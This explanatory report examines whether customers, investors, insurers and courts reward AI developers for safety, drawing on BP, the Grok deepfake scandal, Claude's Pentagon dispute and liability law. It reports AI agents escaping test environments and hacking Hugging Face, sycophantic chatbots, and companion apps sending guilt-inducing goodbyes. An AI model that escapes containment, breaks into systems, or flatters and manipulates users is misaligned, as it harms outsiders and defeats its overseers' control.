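In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and caused a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The spill harmed fishing crews, hotel owners and wildlife along the coast. Drivers buying BP petrol hundreds of miles away were in no danger, and the petrol was as good as before.

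Some drivers punished BP for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The economists Barrage, Chyn and Hastings found that sales and profit margins at BP stations fell afterward. This is hard to explain if customers care only about themselves, and it is the best evidence against the view that harming outsiders costs a company nothing in the market.

However, BP was unusually easy for customers to punish. The spill was on television for months, BP's name is on all its stations, and angry drivers can switch with almost no inconvenience, often to a rival's station across the road. Few of the electroplating company's customers would have heard about the sewer, and finding a new supplier might have taken months.

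Barrage and colleagues also found that the losses were smaller where BP had previously advertised more heavily as an environmentally friendly company. Klein and Leffler had treated advertising as collateral that a firm loses when it betrays its customers' trust, but BP's advertising worked more like insurance, because it reduced the company's losses after the accident. A company that can use advertising to reduce its losses from an accident has less reason to spend money on preventing one.

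Independent owners ran most of the American stations that carried BP's name, so when drivers stayed away, part of the loss fell on local businesses that had no say in how BP drilled for oil. BP's own legal and clean-up costs ran to tens of billions of dollars, far more than a temporary fall in petrol sales could have cost it.

### How harm to strangers can reach a company

When a firm harms strangers, its customers may leave out of anger, as BP's did, but they may also leave out of self-interest if they see the harm as a warning about what might happen to them. Lott and colleagues describe an argument that a company caught falsifying its pollution records may lose customers who start to wonder whether it also lies about quality.

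People who do business with a polluter may also demand better terms because they dislike what it does. This could matter more for an AI developer's staff than for its customers, because experienced AI researchers are scarce and rival developers are eager to hire them. As a hypothetical example, if 50 researchers resigned over a scandal and each cost $5 million to replace, the developer would lose $250 million even if it kept all its customers. The threat of resignations does not deter a company whose staff don't mind the harm.

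A business buyer may drop a supplier to protect its own reputation. If a supplier is in the news because its model produced sexual images, a bank that uses the model for its chatbot could face awkward questions from customers, even if the bank's chatbot has never produced one. But the bank has much less to fear if nobody knows whose model it uses. Many downstream firms don't advertise this, which protects both them and the model provider.

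The studies of pollution and British banks suggest that these effects are usually weak. They would probably be strongest when the developer has a famous consumer product and close rivals, and the failure is easy to film.

### Deepfakes, fraud and attacks on other people's systems

Some AI harms to outsiders are more likely than others to make the developer lose customers. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers without being told to, the developer's business customers would worry, since they may have given the same agent access to their own systems. They could reasonably treat the attack as a sign of a faulty product. If a criminal had told the agent to break in, these customers would learn much less about their own risk, and an agent that follows instructions well might even appeal to them.

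Fraud is easier for customers to ignore. Someone who loses their savings to a convincing message usually can't tell whether a model wrote it, or which one. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that criminals' use of AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and sexual images is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remains limited. Without figures for each developer, customers who want to avoid the worst developer can't tell which it is.

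Sexual deepfakes are usually just as hard to trace, but the Grok scandal of January 2026 was an exception. People on the social network X used Grok, a chatbot made by X's owner, xAI, to turn photographs of real women, and of some children, into sexual images. They could make the request in a public reply to someone's photograph, and Grok would post the result underneath, so the public could see both the victims and the product responsible.

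The users who asked for the images had no reason to leave. One of the company's first responses was to limit Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, which kept them available to the customers who brought in money. Several US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but the apps stayed available that month. Advertisers on X had a commercial reason to object because their brands could appear beside the images. But an advertiser that cared only about its brand would have been satisfied if the images had moved elsewhere.

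Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X. Within days, X said it would stop Grok from editing photographs to show real people in revealing clothing.

The timing suggests that governments had more influence than customers, as the studies of polluters would predict, but it doesn't prove this. Public anger had helped push the governments to act, and X may also have feared losing users. Many of the women used X and could leave, so they were not complete outsiders. xAI's shares also didn't trade on a stock exchange, so researchers can't repeat the calculation they used for polluters and banks. But a national block takes away every customer in the country, including those who liked the feature.

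## Whether people and companies choose AI products for their safety

Each customer decides individually whether a safer product is worth paying more for or switching to, whereas a government can block Grok for a whole country. Many Americans said in 2026 polls that they worried about AI, yet more of them were using it.

### Distrust and daily use

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. In the survey, 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, but the size of the rise is uncertain because Pew had changed the question. About six in ten were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly.

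Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports similar results from March. The share of adults who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in a year, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%.

Trust in AI was already low and has changed little as use has risen. In the Quinnipiac poll, 76% trusted information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever, about the same as in 2025. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%, which was still higher than in 2023 and 2024. The fall was steepest among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%.

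People can sensibly use a product they distrust if they check its answers or keep it for tasks where mistakes do little harm. Much of their worry is also about society. In Pew's survey, 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, but only 31% expected it to be bad for them personally. Someone who cancels a subscription out of fear for other people's jobs loses a useful tool without saving any of those jobs.

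Gioino reports that Dario Amodei blames the public's poor opinion of AI on the industry's failure so far to deliver benefits such as cures for diseases. If he is right, some people who dislike AI want it to be more useful rather than safer. The polls can't settle this because their questions are mostly about AI in general rather than about choosing between a safer product and a cheaper one.

### What users say they would pay

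Choice experiments come closer. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, asked 1,999 American users of AI assistants to choose six times between two invented subscription plans, or neither. The plans differed in price and in three practices: whether people could review users' conversations, whether the developer trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou then fitted a score for each plan:

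U = β₁ × review + β₂ × training + β₃ × ads + β₄ × price + ε

Each practice counts as 1 if the plan includes it and 0 if it doesn't, and ε covers everything else that affects the choice. Dividing a practice's β by the price's β gives the monthly discount that would make up for it.

People valued avoiding human review at $11.20 a month, avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46, and avoiding training on their data at $2.97. For highly sensitive tasks, they valued avoiding human review at $15.24. These amounts are large for products that often cost about $20 a month.

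However, only 18% of the same people had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60% didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Users who did know used more protective tools, such as temporary chats, and knowing made a bigger difference than an extra point of concern on a five-point scale. Zou concludes that ignorance holds people back more than indifference does. That fits the view that markets can reward safety that buyers can see. But all three practices affect the user, so the experiment doesn't measure what users would pay to protect anyone else.

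How much performance people say they will give up for security depends on the setting. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) describes a survey about automated decisions, in which participants weighed a system's accuracy against how hard it was for outsiders to manipulate. For mortgages and jobs, they tended to choose a compromise with slight inaccuracy and a moderate risk of manipulation. For insurance, they chose the most accurate system.

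Surveys of existing customers may also miss the people who value safety most. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), an experiment with real stakes, participants could use an AI service that might leak their data and could bid for a label that protected their privacy. In the paper's model, a participant gets 35 units from using the AI and 20 from doing without it, before any harm from a leak. Someone who puts the expected harm at 6 units uses the AI and would pay up to 6 for the label. Someone who puts it at 25 doesn't use the AI, but would pay up to 15 for the label, the difference between using the AI safely and doing without it.

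The model therefore predicts higher bids from non-users than from users. Zou surveyed only users, so a developer relying on figures like these could underestimate how many new customers a safer product would win. But worried people may not become buyers. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents, people who trusted AI more were more likely to be willing to pay a monthly fee, while concern about privacy made no clear difference.

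Answers to hypothetical questions are most useful for ranking what people care about once they know the facts. Real customers don't get an accurate description of each plan's hidden practices, and survey respondents who say they value privacy don't have to pay for it.

### Claude's rise after the Pentagon dispute

By Saturday, 28 February 2026, Claude was the most downloaded app in Apple's US store, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). The day before, Anthropic had lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government also moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours later.

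Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, cites estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% in one day, and one-star reviews rose by 775%. Claude's US downloads grew by 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that more than a million people a day signed up the following week.

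These percentages make the backlash look bigger than it was. The number of daily US ChatGPT users fell by 13% on the Saturday but was only about 2% lower than a week earlier, so much of the fall was probably the usual weekend dip. Lee also notes that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times larger than Claude's. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* points out that ten million weekly users would be only about 1% of ChatGPT's total.

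ChatGPT returned to the top of the chart around 9 March, and 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store after DoD* (2026) called the backlash short-lived. But the chart ranks apps by new downloads, so it doesn't show whether people who had already switched kept using their new app. Apptopia's monthly briefs, *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), track each app's share of daily users in the United States.

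| | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.5% | about 4% | 10% | 13.1% |
| ChatGPT | 45.3% | 42% | 38.7% | 38.1% |

Claude's share kept growing for at least a month after it lost first place. But Statcounter, which measures share by the visits that chatbots send to other websites, found that Claude's share more than doubled to 2.91% in March and then fell to 2.66% in April, according to TechRadar (2026).

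The dispute can't explain the whole rise. Claude ranked 124th in the US store in late January and had reached the top ten by 13 February, after a Super Bowl advertisement that mocked OpenAI's plan to put adverts in ChatGPT. ChatGPT's share of daily US users was also already falling, from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, and Apptopia names Google's Gemini as the main beneficiary.

#### A safer product or a political stand?

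9to5Mac attributed Claude's first place to the dispute, not to a new feature, and Claude had not suddenly become a safer product. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* describes how Anthropic loosened its safety policy that same week, narrowing the conditions under which it would delay a dangerous model. Downloads rose sharply even though customers who wanted the most cautious developer had a reason to be disappointed.

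Politics mattered to at least some of the people who switched. President Trump had attacked Anthropic as a "Radical Left AI company," and some users cited a pro-Trump donation by OpenAI's president as a reason to leave ChatGPT, according to Axios. These users may have chosen Claude to protest against the government.

Yet surveillance and autonomous weapons mostly threaten people other than the person downloading the app. If users switched because of those limits, they rewarded a company for protecting outsiders, which purely self-interested customers would not do. Some of that reward was financial, as Claude's in-app subscription revenue rose by 28% and then 25% on the first two days. As with the drivers who avoided BP, the issue was widely reported and switching was easy, but few safety decisions at an AI company are that visible.

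The dispute also didn't give Claude a lasting reputation for trustworthiness among people who didn't use it. In Zou's survey in June, four months later, only 41% of people who knew of Claude but didn't use it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 54% for ChatGPT and 60% for Gemini among their own non-users. Among Claude's users, the figure was 76%. Using Claude may have made people trust it, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to start using it.

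### When users prefer the riskier behaviour

Users' complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025, but their approval had also helped cause the problem, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the people who tried the new version before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and released the update.

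The model behind that update, GPT-4o, kept many devoted users even after OpenAI reversed the change. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which it described as less prone to flattery. Users protested that the new model was cold, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite more protests, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That could be around 900,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. Only paying customers could choose it by then, so its share among people with a choice was higher. The people who chose it didn't necessarily want a less safe model, since many liked its warmth or its writing. But a developer that reduces the risk of emotional dependence may have to remove some of the qualities these customers pay for.

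Making a chatbot more flattering doesn't always make it sell better. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people tasks such as investing money or dividing it with a stranger. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, some talked to a version instructed to flatter them more, and the rest didn't talk to a chatbot.

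The ordinary chatbot was already biased towards the user. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's first inclination. For the flattering version, the difference was 59 points. Participants found the flattering version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less willing to use it again, though that result was only weakly significant. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already flatter users about as much as users like.

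In experiments on personal conflicts, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that people preferred a flattering model and were more willing to return to it, although it made them less willing to repair the relationship. This is compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's findings, because Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering model with one that flattered much less, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann made an already flattering model flatter more. People also want good information when deciding how to invest, while in a quarrel they may just want to hear that they are right.

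Companion chatbots, which people use as friends or romantic partners, are still a small part of the market. In Pew's survey, 4% of US adults had used a chatbot for companionship and 10% for emotional support. Customers of these products are paying largely for emotional attachment. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that some apps answered a user's goodbye with needy or guilt-inducing messages, which could keep people talking for longer. The same messages also led people to say they were more likely to quit the app, so companies that use them may lose customers later.

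In late 2025, Character.AI, one of the largest companion services, stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. By then, families were suing the company over harm to teenagers, and regulators were putting pressure on it. Its young users hadn't asked for the restriction, and many were upset by it.

### Why businesses buy Claude

Business buyers are the better test of Anthropic's claim that safety sells, because they can run trials and write safety requirements into contracts. Gioino suggests that buyers reassured by Anthropic's safety message may have been inclined to trust the company anyway.

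The rival explanation is that Anthropic sold better coding tools. In Zou's survey, Claude was people's main assistant for 33% of coding tasks but had a 7% share overall. If people chose it mainly for safety, we would expect it to do well wherever a bad answer could hurt them, but it was much less popular for companionship than for coding. The survey covered individuals rather than purchasing departments, although about a third of Claude's paying users had a plan from an employer or school.

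The best-known surveys of business buyers come from investors in AI companies. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on language models and had 54% of the coding market. Earlier that year, Menlo had found that businesses changed models mainly for better performance. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 technology chiefs in 2025 and found that security and cost had become more important to them relative to accuracy. Even investors who would benefit from evidence that safety attracts buyers attributed buyers' choices mainly to performance.

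Low prices may also have helped. Cursor, a competitor of Claude Code, estimated that a $200 Claude Code subscription could use $5,000 worth of computing, up from $2,000, according to TBPN Digest's *The Anthropic vs. OpenAI app store war* (2026). If that competitor's estimate is roughly right, heavy users had a strong reason unrelated to safety to choose Claude.

But safety and reliability largely overlap in coding, since an agent that deletes the wrong database is both unreliable and unsafe. The success of Claude's coding tools therefore doesn't refute Anthropic's claim, though it suggests that the safety that customers bought was mostly reliability.

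#### Protection for the buyer

Companies usually ask an AI supplier to keep their data private, give accurate answers and let them control what an agent can do. These demands can help outsiders too. If a bank requires a person to approve every payment an agent makes, the agent will also find it harder to send a stranger's money to a criminal. But as with audits, the bank's demands don't cover dangers that don't affect it, such as an AI helping someone make biological weapons.

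A buyer may even want fewer protections for the public. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the Pentagon replaced Anthropic with OpenAI in a deal worth up to $200 million. OpenAI said it had secured similar safeguards, which critics disputed. Anthropic also lost partnerships with defence contractors. Its refusal attracted consumers but drove away one of the world's largest customers.

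### OpenAI's growth after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Although the breach hit an outside company, it was also a warning to businesses that used OpenAI's agents.

OpenAI's revenue kept growing. Its finance chief said its annualised revenue for 2025 was more than $20 billion, according to Sherwood News. The Business Times reported a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of over $40 billion in mid-August 2026, about a month after the breach. In late September, Axios put annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources.

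None of these figures is audited, and the last one didn't come from the company. The reports may also use different measures of revenue, which would distort the apparent growth of about 75% in seven weeks. A run rate of $70 billion implies revenue of about $5.8 billion in a typical recent month, but it is a poor guide to OpenAI's revenue over a year if customers leave later. OpenAI announced its figure of 900 million weekly users in February, before the breach, so it can't be used to tell whether people left afterwards.

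Even accurate growth figures wouldn't show that customers ignored the breach, because revenue might have grown faster without it. If OpenAI's run rate would otherwise have reached $80 billion, for example, the breach cost the company $10 billion a year in sales. OpenAI also began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September, which may have increased sales, and its pause of some training after the breach may have reassured customers. Many businesses also buy AI under contracts that they can't cancel within weeks.

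Customers who wanted a safer supplier also had no obvious alternative. TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026) notes that agents powered by Anthropic's models had escaped their test environments too. A company considering a move from OpenAI to Anthropic because of the breach would have had to judge which firm's failures were worse.

Lauren Kornutick, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, advised companies to add their own controls and to require independent assessments when they buy from outside suppliers. She also suggested asking whether every task needs one of the most advanced models. Following this advice would reduce a company's own risk, and OpenAI could lose some sales if customers moved simple tasks to cheaper models. But it would reward a safer developer only if the independent assessments changed which developer customers chose.

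### What would reveal a safety premium

A safety premium is the extra money buyers pay, or the extra business a developer wins, because a product is safer. Measuring it requires comparing products that differ in safety but are otherwise alike.

*PRISM-X* (2026) describes a suitable way to ask consumers how much they value an AI assistant. Participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four assistants. The researchers then picked one assistant at random, and anyone who had bid at least its price could subscribe at that price. Since the bid didn't affect the price, participants did best by bidding what the subscription was worth to them. Bidding lower could lose them a subscription worth its price, while bidding higher could commit them to overpaying.

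Researchers could offer everyone the same model this way and tell a randomly chosen half that an independent laboratory had verified its safety. If that half bid an average of $5.60 a week and the other half bid $5.00, the premium for safety would be 60 cents. Researchers could then vary whom the safeguard protects. If people paid 60 cents more for a model that kept their own data safe but only 5 cents more for one that refused to help criminals attack strangers, that would be direct evidence that customers pay for safety mostly to protect themselves.

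For businesses, contracts and sales records would be more informative than surveys. Suppose an outside tester published safety test results for one supplier's model but not for a rival's similar model, and neither company changed its price or performance. If sales of the tested model then grew by 12% and sales of the rival's by 9%, publication would have added about three percentage points of growth, provided that the two had been growing at the same rate before. Researchers would also need to see which contracts the supplier lost and what the buyers had asked for.

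The Hugging Face breach could provide a similar test. Customers who had given OpenAI's agents access to their systems had more to fear than those who used only its chatbot. If the breach frightened them, their spending should have fallen relative to that of the chatbot users. If customers who were never at risk also cut their spending, that would suggest they cared about the harm to Hugging Face or had lost trust in OpenAI as a whole. OpenAI has the account records to make this comparison, but outsiders see only its total revenue.

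## Whether investors, insurers and courts put a price on AI risk

Outsiders can't see how many customers OpenAI lost after the Hugging Face breach, but an accident can also cost a developer money in other ways. Investors can pay less for its shares, insurers can charge it more or refuse to cover it, and courts can make it compensate people who never bought its products. Any of these would add to D, the developer's own loss from an accident.

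### Share prices after AI failures

Event studies of AI failures have mostly covered companies that use AI rather than those that train the leading models. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) includes five US companies. Their average short-term abnormal return after an AI incident was −21.04%, a fall about twenty times as large as is usual after an air crash. Shares across the financial industry fell by 0.13% over three days.

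A single large loss can skew an average of five companies. If one lost 85% of its value and the other four lost 5% each, the average loss would be 21%. The companies that had incidents also had weaker cash flow and a higher risk of bankruptcy than those without, so some may already have been in financial trouble. In a broader sample of 120 AI service failures at listed companies, share prices fell too, but large firms lost less than small ones. A loss of a fifth is therefore a poor forecast of what a developer worth a trillion dollars would lose.

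Investors do react to AI news when they can tell whose revenue it threatens. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), an exploratory event study of news about what AI agents can do, found that share prices fell most at companies whose revenue the technology most directly threatened. The study did not cover safety failures.

### Valuations before and after the 2026 incidents

In late May 2026, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). From July, a series of reports revealed that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers had broken into outside computer systems. On 19 November, Anthropic became the first leading model developer to list on a stock exchange. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* puts its value at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price and $1.75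 trillion at the first day's close. The wider market fell by more than 2% that day.

OpenAI was also seeking a higher valuation. Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 29 September that the company wanted to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. A day earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. But investors had not agreed to OpenAI's target valuation, and the talks may have begun before the Astra news came out.

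Anthropic's growth could have hidden a discount that investors applied because of the incidents. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, twelve times the figure a year earlier, so investors could have valued the company several percent lower than they otherwise would have and still paid far more than in May.

Researchers can study future incidents more directly now that Anthropic's shares trade. At the company's first closing value, a 1% fall, which is typical after air crashes, would cost shareholders $17.5 billion. If a shortcut in testing raised the yearly chance of such a fall by one percentage point, the expected loss would be $175 million a year, or about one day's revenue in the third quarter. If the shortcut also let the company release a model two weeks earlier, and that model increased sales by a tenth, the earlier release would bring in about $260 million before costs,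 so a market reaction of that size would not reliably deter the shortcut.

Shareholders can't easily outvote the managers either. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that a single special share gives Anthropic's founders 50.1% of the vote on ordinary matters. But investors can still demand a higher return on the new money Anthropic will need. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, but Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Each extra percentage point of interest on $100 billion of debt would cost it $1 billion a year.

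Investors have no such way to charge for the risk of extinction. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone, so an investor who feared that outcome would gain nothing by selling one to buy the other.

### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, devoted 38 pages of its prospectus to them. The length of Anthropic's section is weak evidence that investors demanded more safety, because companies going public routinely disclose many risks, partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue.

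The commercial claims are more informative. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes an earlier draft in which Anthropic said it believed "the market will reward" reliable, trustworthy and secure AI. But Anthropic also warned that the returns on its safety spending were uncertain, and it did not disclose the amount. It had separately reported that safety work used roughly 6% of its research computing in one sample week in July.

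Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue and that it has to keep releasing them to stay at the frontier. These statements are more guarded than Daniela Amodei's remark that safety is good for business. They may also be a better guide to what the company can back up with evidence, since investors can sue over a misleading prospectus.

Anthropic also warned that a serious accident at any frontier developer could damage the industry's reputation and Anthropic's own business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. An investor who agreed would worry about the most careless developer as well as the one they had invested in.

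### How an insurance premium can reward care

Insurance covers part of what a developer owes after an accident, which on its own reduces the파 financial penalty for carelessness. It encourages care only if careful developers pay lower premiums. Suppose two developers are each insured for the $100 million they would owe after an accident, and one has a 2% yearly chance of an accident while the other has a 1% chance. Ignoring its own costs, an insurer that could tell them apart would charge them $2 million and $1 million a year, so the riskier developer could cut its premium by $1 million by matching the other's precautions. If the insurer couldn't tell them apart, it would charge both $1.5 million, and neither could lower its premium by being safer.

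An insurer can inspect clients before it sets a price, to tell the safer ones from the riskier ones. It can also require precautions, refuse to cover dangers it can't assess, or make the client pay the first part of any loss.

Insurers may pay for precautions that no client would buy alone. A post from the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the neighbours. The homeowner ignores that benefit, but an insurer that covers most of the neighbourhood gains from it through fewer claims. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers could fund safety research they would all use, if the research prevented enough insured losses to cover its cost.

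### Which AI harms insurers will cover

Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general business liability policies across 49 US states, according to a review of state filings cited in Hunton's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. An insurer can file an exclusion without using it in every policy, and Hunton describes the rollout so far as limited. Great American and W. R. Berkley were among the insurers that sought regulators' permission to exclude AI claims, according to a news summary by AllMind AI. Mosaic, a specialist insurer, covers some software with AI built into it but not the risks of large language models, which its head of cyber insurance in Europe called "too much of a black box," according to Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's*.

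Other policies cover AI explicitly, with conditions. Hunton says some cover only models that the customer has declared to the insurer and uses for the declared purpose. Others exclude systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out most language models, since Anthropic concedes that developers can't fully control what a model does. These conditions make a business keep track of its AI, but a policy that requires only a model's name and purpose can still cover a dangerous model.

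Older insurance policies that don't mention AI may still pay for some AI losses. How much of that coverage a new exclusion removes depends on its wording. An exclusion for claims "arising out of" AI output can apply even when AI played only a small part in the loss, while an exclusion for claims "for" a particular loss is narrower.

Developers have also struggled to buy enough insurance for themselves. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic considered using investors' money to settle lawsuits because insurers would not fully cover the risks, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). Sellers's *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026) reports that Anthropic later disclosed that insurance had not fully paid for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

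A developer without insurance still has a reason to be careful, because it pays for its own accidents. It may have a stronger reason than a fully insured rival whose premium doesn't depend on its precautions. But the uninsured developer has no insurer with money at stake to check its work.

### Why rare, shared failures are hard to insure

Insurers manage ordinary risks by covering many customers who are unlikely to have accidents at the same time. If 10,000 businesses each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million, and their accidents are unrelated, an insurer covering them all expects to pay $100 million a year and will very rarely pay more than $130 million. A premium slightly above $10,000 per business covers this.

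Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same AI model and a single fault hits them all at once. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. It has to keep about $10 billion available. If holding that money costs 5% a year, the insurer's annual costs rise by $500 million and the premium rises to about $60,000 per business. An insurance executive quoted in AllMind AI's summary similarly said that insurers can absorb a single $400 million loss but not thousands of losses at once.

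The higher premium also does little to reward the businesses for being careful, because most of it reflects the chance that the shared model fails, which they can't control. The model's provider can, but an insurer would have to measure the provider's safety to give it a discount.

Insurers also have little data on rare events. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 90% if the yearly risk is 1 in 100, and 99% if it is 1 in 1,000. Ten years without a disaster therefore barely help insurers tell the two risks apart, although the expected loss is ten times greater at the higher risk. Tracey-Lee Kus of the insurance broker Aon told a conference in April 2026 that cyber insurers set prices from past claims and write policies for 12 months at a time, Insurance Times reports. A developer may release several models in that time. Insurers can instead base premiums on imagined disasters, but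 those premiums are only as accurate as the guesses behind them. CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, has developed six families of AI scenarios.

Insurance for cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Even so, insurers never developed good ways to verify their customers' security, so they priced the risk without doing much to reduce it. CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents modelled on aviation's system for reporting mistakes. The database would help most with common failures.

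### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence law, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it pays even if it was careful. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, gives the example of blasting with dynamite, where some danger remains whatever the precautions.

The invented firm whose accidents each cost society $1 billion could reduce its yearly risk from 1% to 0.32% for $2.2 million. That would prevent about $6.8 million of expected harm, so a well-informed court would call the firm negligent if it didn't do so. Once it had taken that precaution, it would owe nothing under negligence for the accidents that still happened, but under strict liability it would pay about $3.2 million a year for them on average. If its product earned only $2 million a year after the cost of prevention, the firm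 would withdraw it under strict liability but not under negligence.

Negligence law can still counter a race to the bottom. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a US court faulted a tugboat for having no working radio. Tugs commonly went without one, but a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. By that reasoning, a developer could not excuse poor testing merely by showing that its rivals' testing was just as poor.

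But negligence is hard to prove in AI cases. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil notes that if an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable however carefully it had trained that person. The law doesn't treat an AI agent as an employee, so Hugging Face would have to show that people at OpenAI were negligent. Its best argument would be that OpenAI had relaxed the models' safeguards for the test, but testing a less restricted model may have been reasonable. Developers also hold most of the evidence. Weil and Porcaro therefore both favour strict liability, and Weil compares advanced AI to a wild animal whose keeper is liable for any harm it does.

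People who agree on little else now support holding AI companies responsible, though not necessarily under strict liability. The Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai names Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia; the White House adviser David Sacks; and Lina Khan, who led the US consumer protection agency under President Biden. According to Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge*, California already bars defendants from arguing that an AI acted on its own, though they can still dispute whether it caused the harm or whether they could have foreseen it.

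FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers in the United States. Some come from users, such as a Florida pastor who blames ChatGPT's medical advice for a blood clot in his lung. Others concern people who may never have used the product. *Product liability*, an editorial in the newspaper DT Next, describes a suit against OpenAI by a woman whose husband was shot dead at Florida State University. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the suspect plan the attack. A coalition of advocacy groups has also sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Courts have decided too little so far for developers to predict what an accident would cost them.

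### Objections to strict liability

In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) reports three objections to strict liability: it might not work, it could hold back open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' markets.

The last two objections follow from how developers release their models. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't control how people use it and may earn nothing from them, so it could owe damages with no revenue to cover them. Supporters could reply that this is a good reason not to publish a dangerous model. The other objection is that a provider that must pay for downstream firms' accidents may prefer to offer the finished service itself, because it can then control how the model is used and keep all the income.

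FIRE, a free-speech organisation, objects that liability would lead developers to make their models refuse useful questions. It cites two mushroom pickers who needed liver transplants after trusting a published guide. They sued the publisher, and a US appeals court rejected the claim because such lawsuits could discourage people from sharing knowledge. The objection is serious for a chatbot's advice but much weaker when an agent breaks into someone's computer, and FIRE accepts that free-speech law may not apply in the same way to everything an AI system does.

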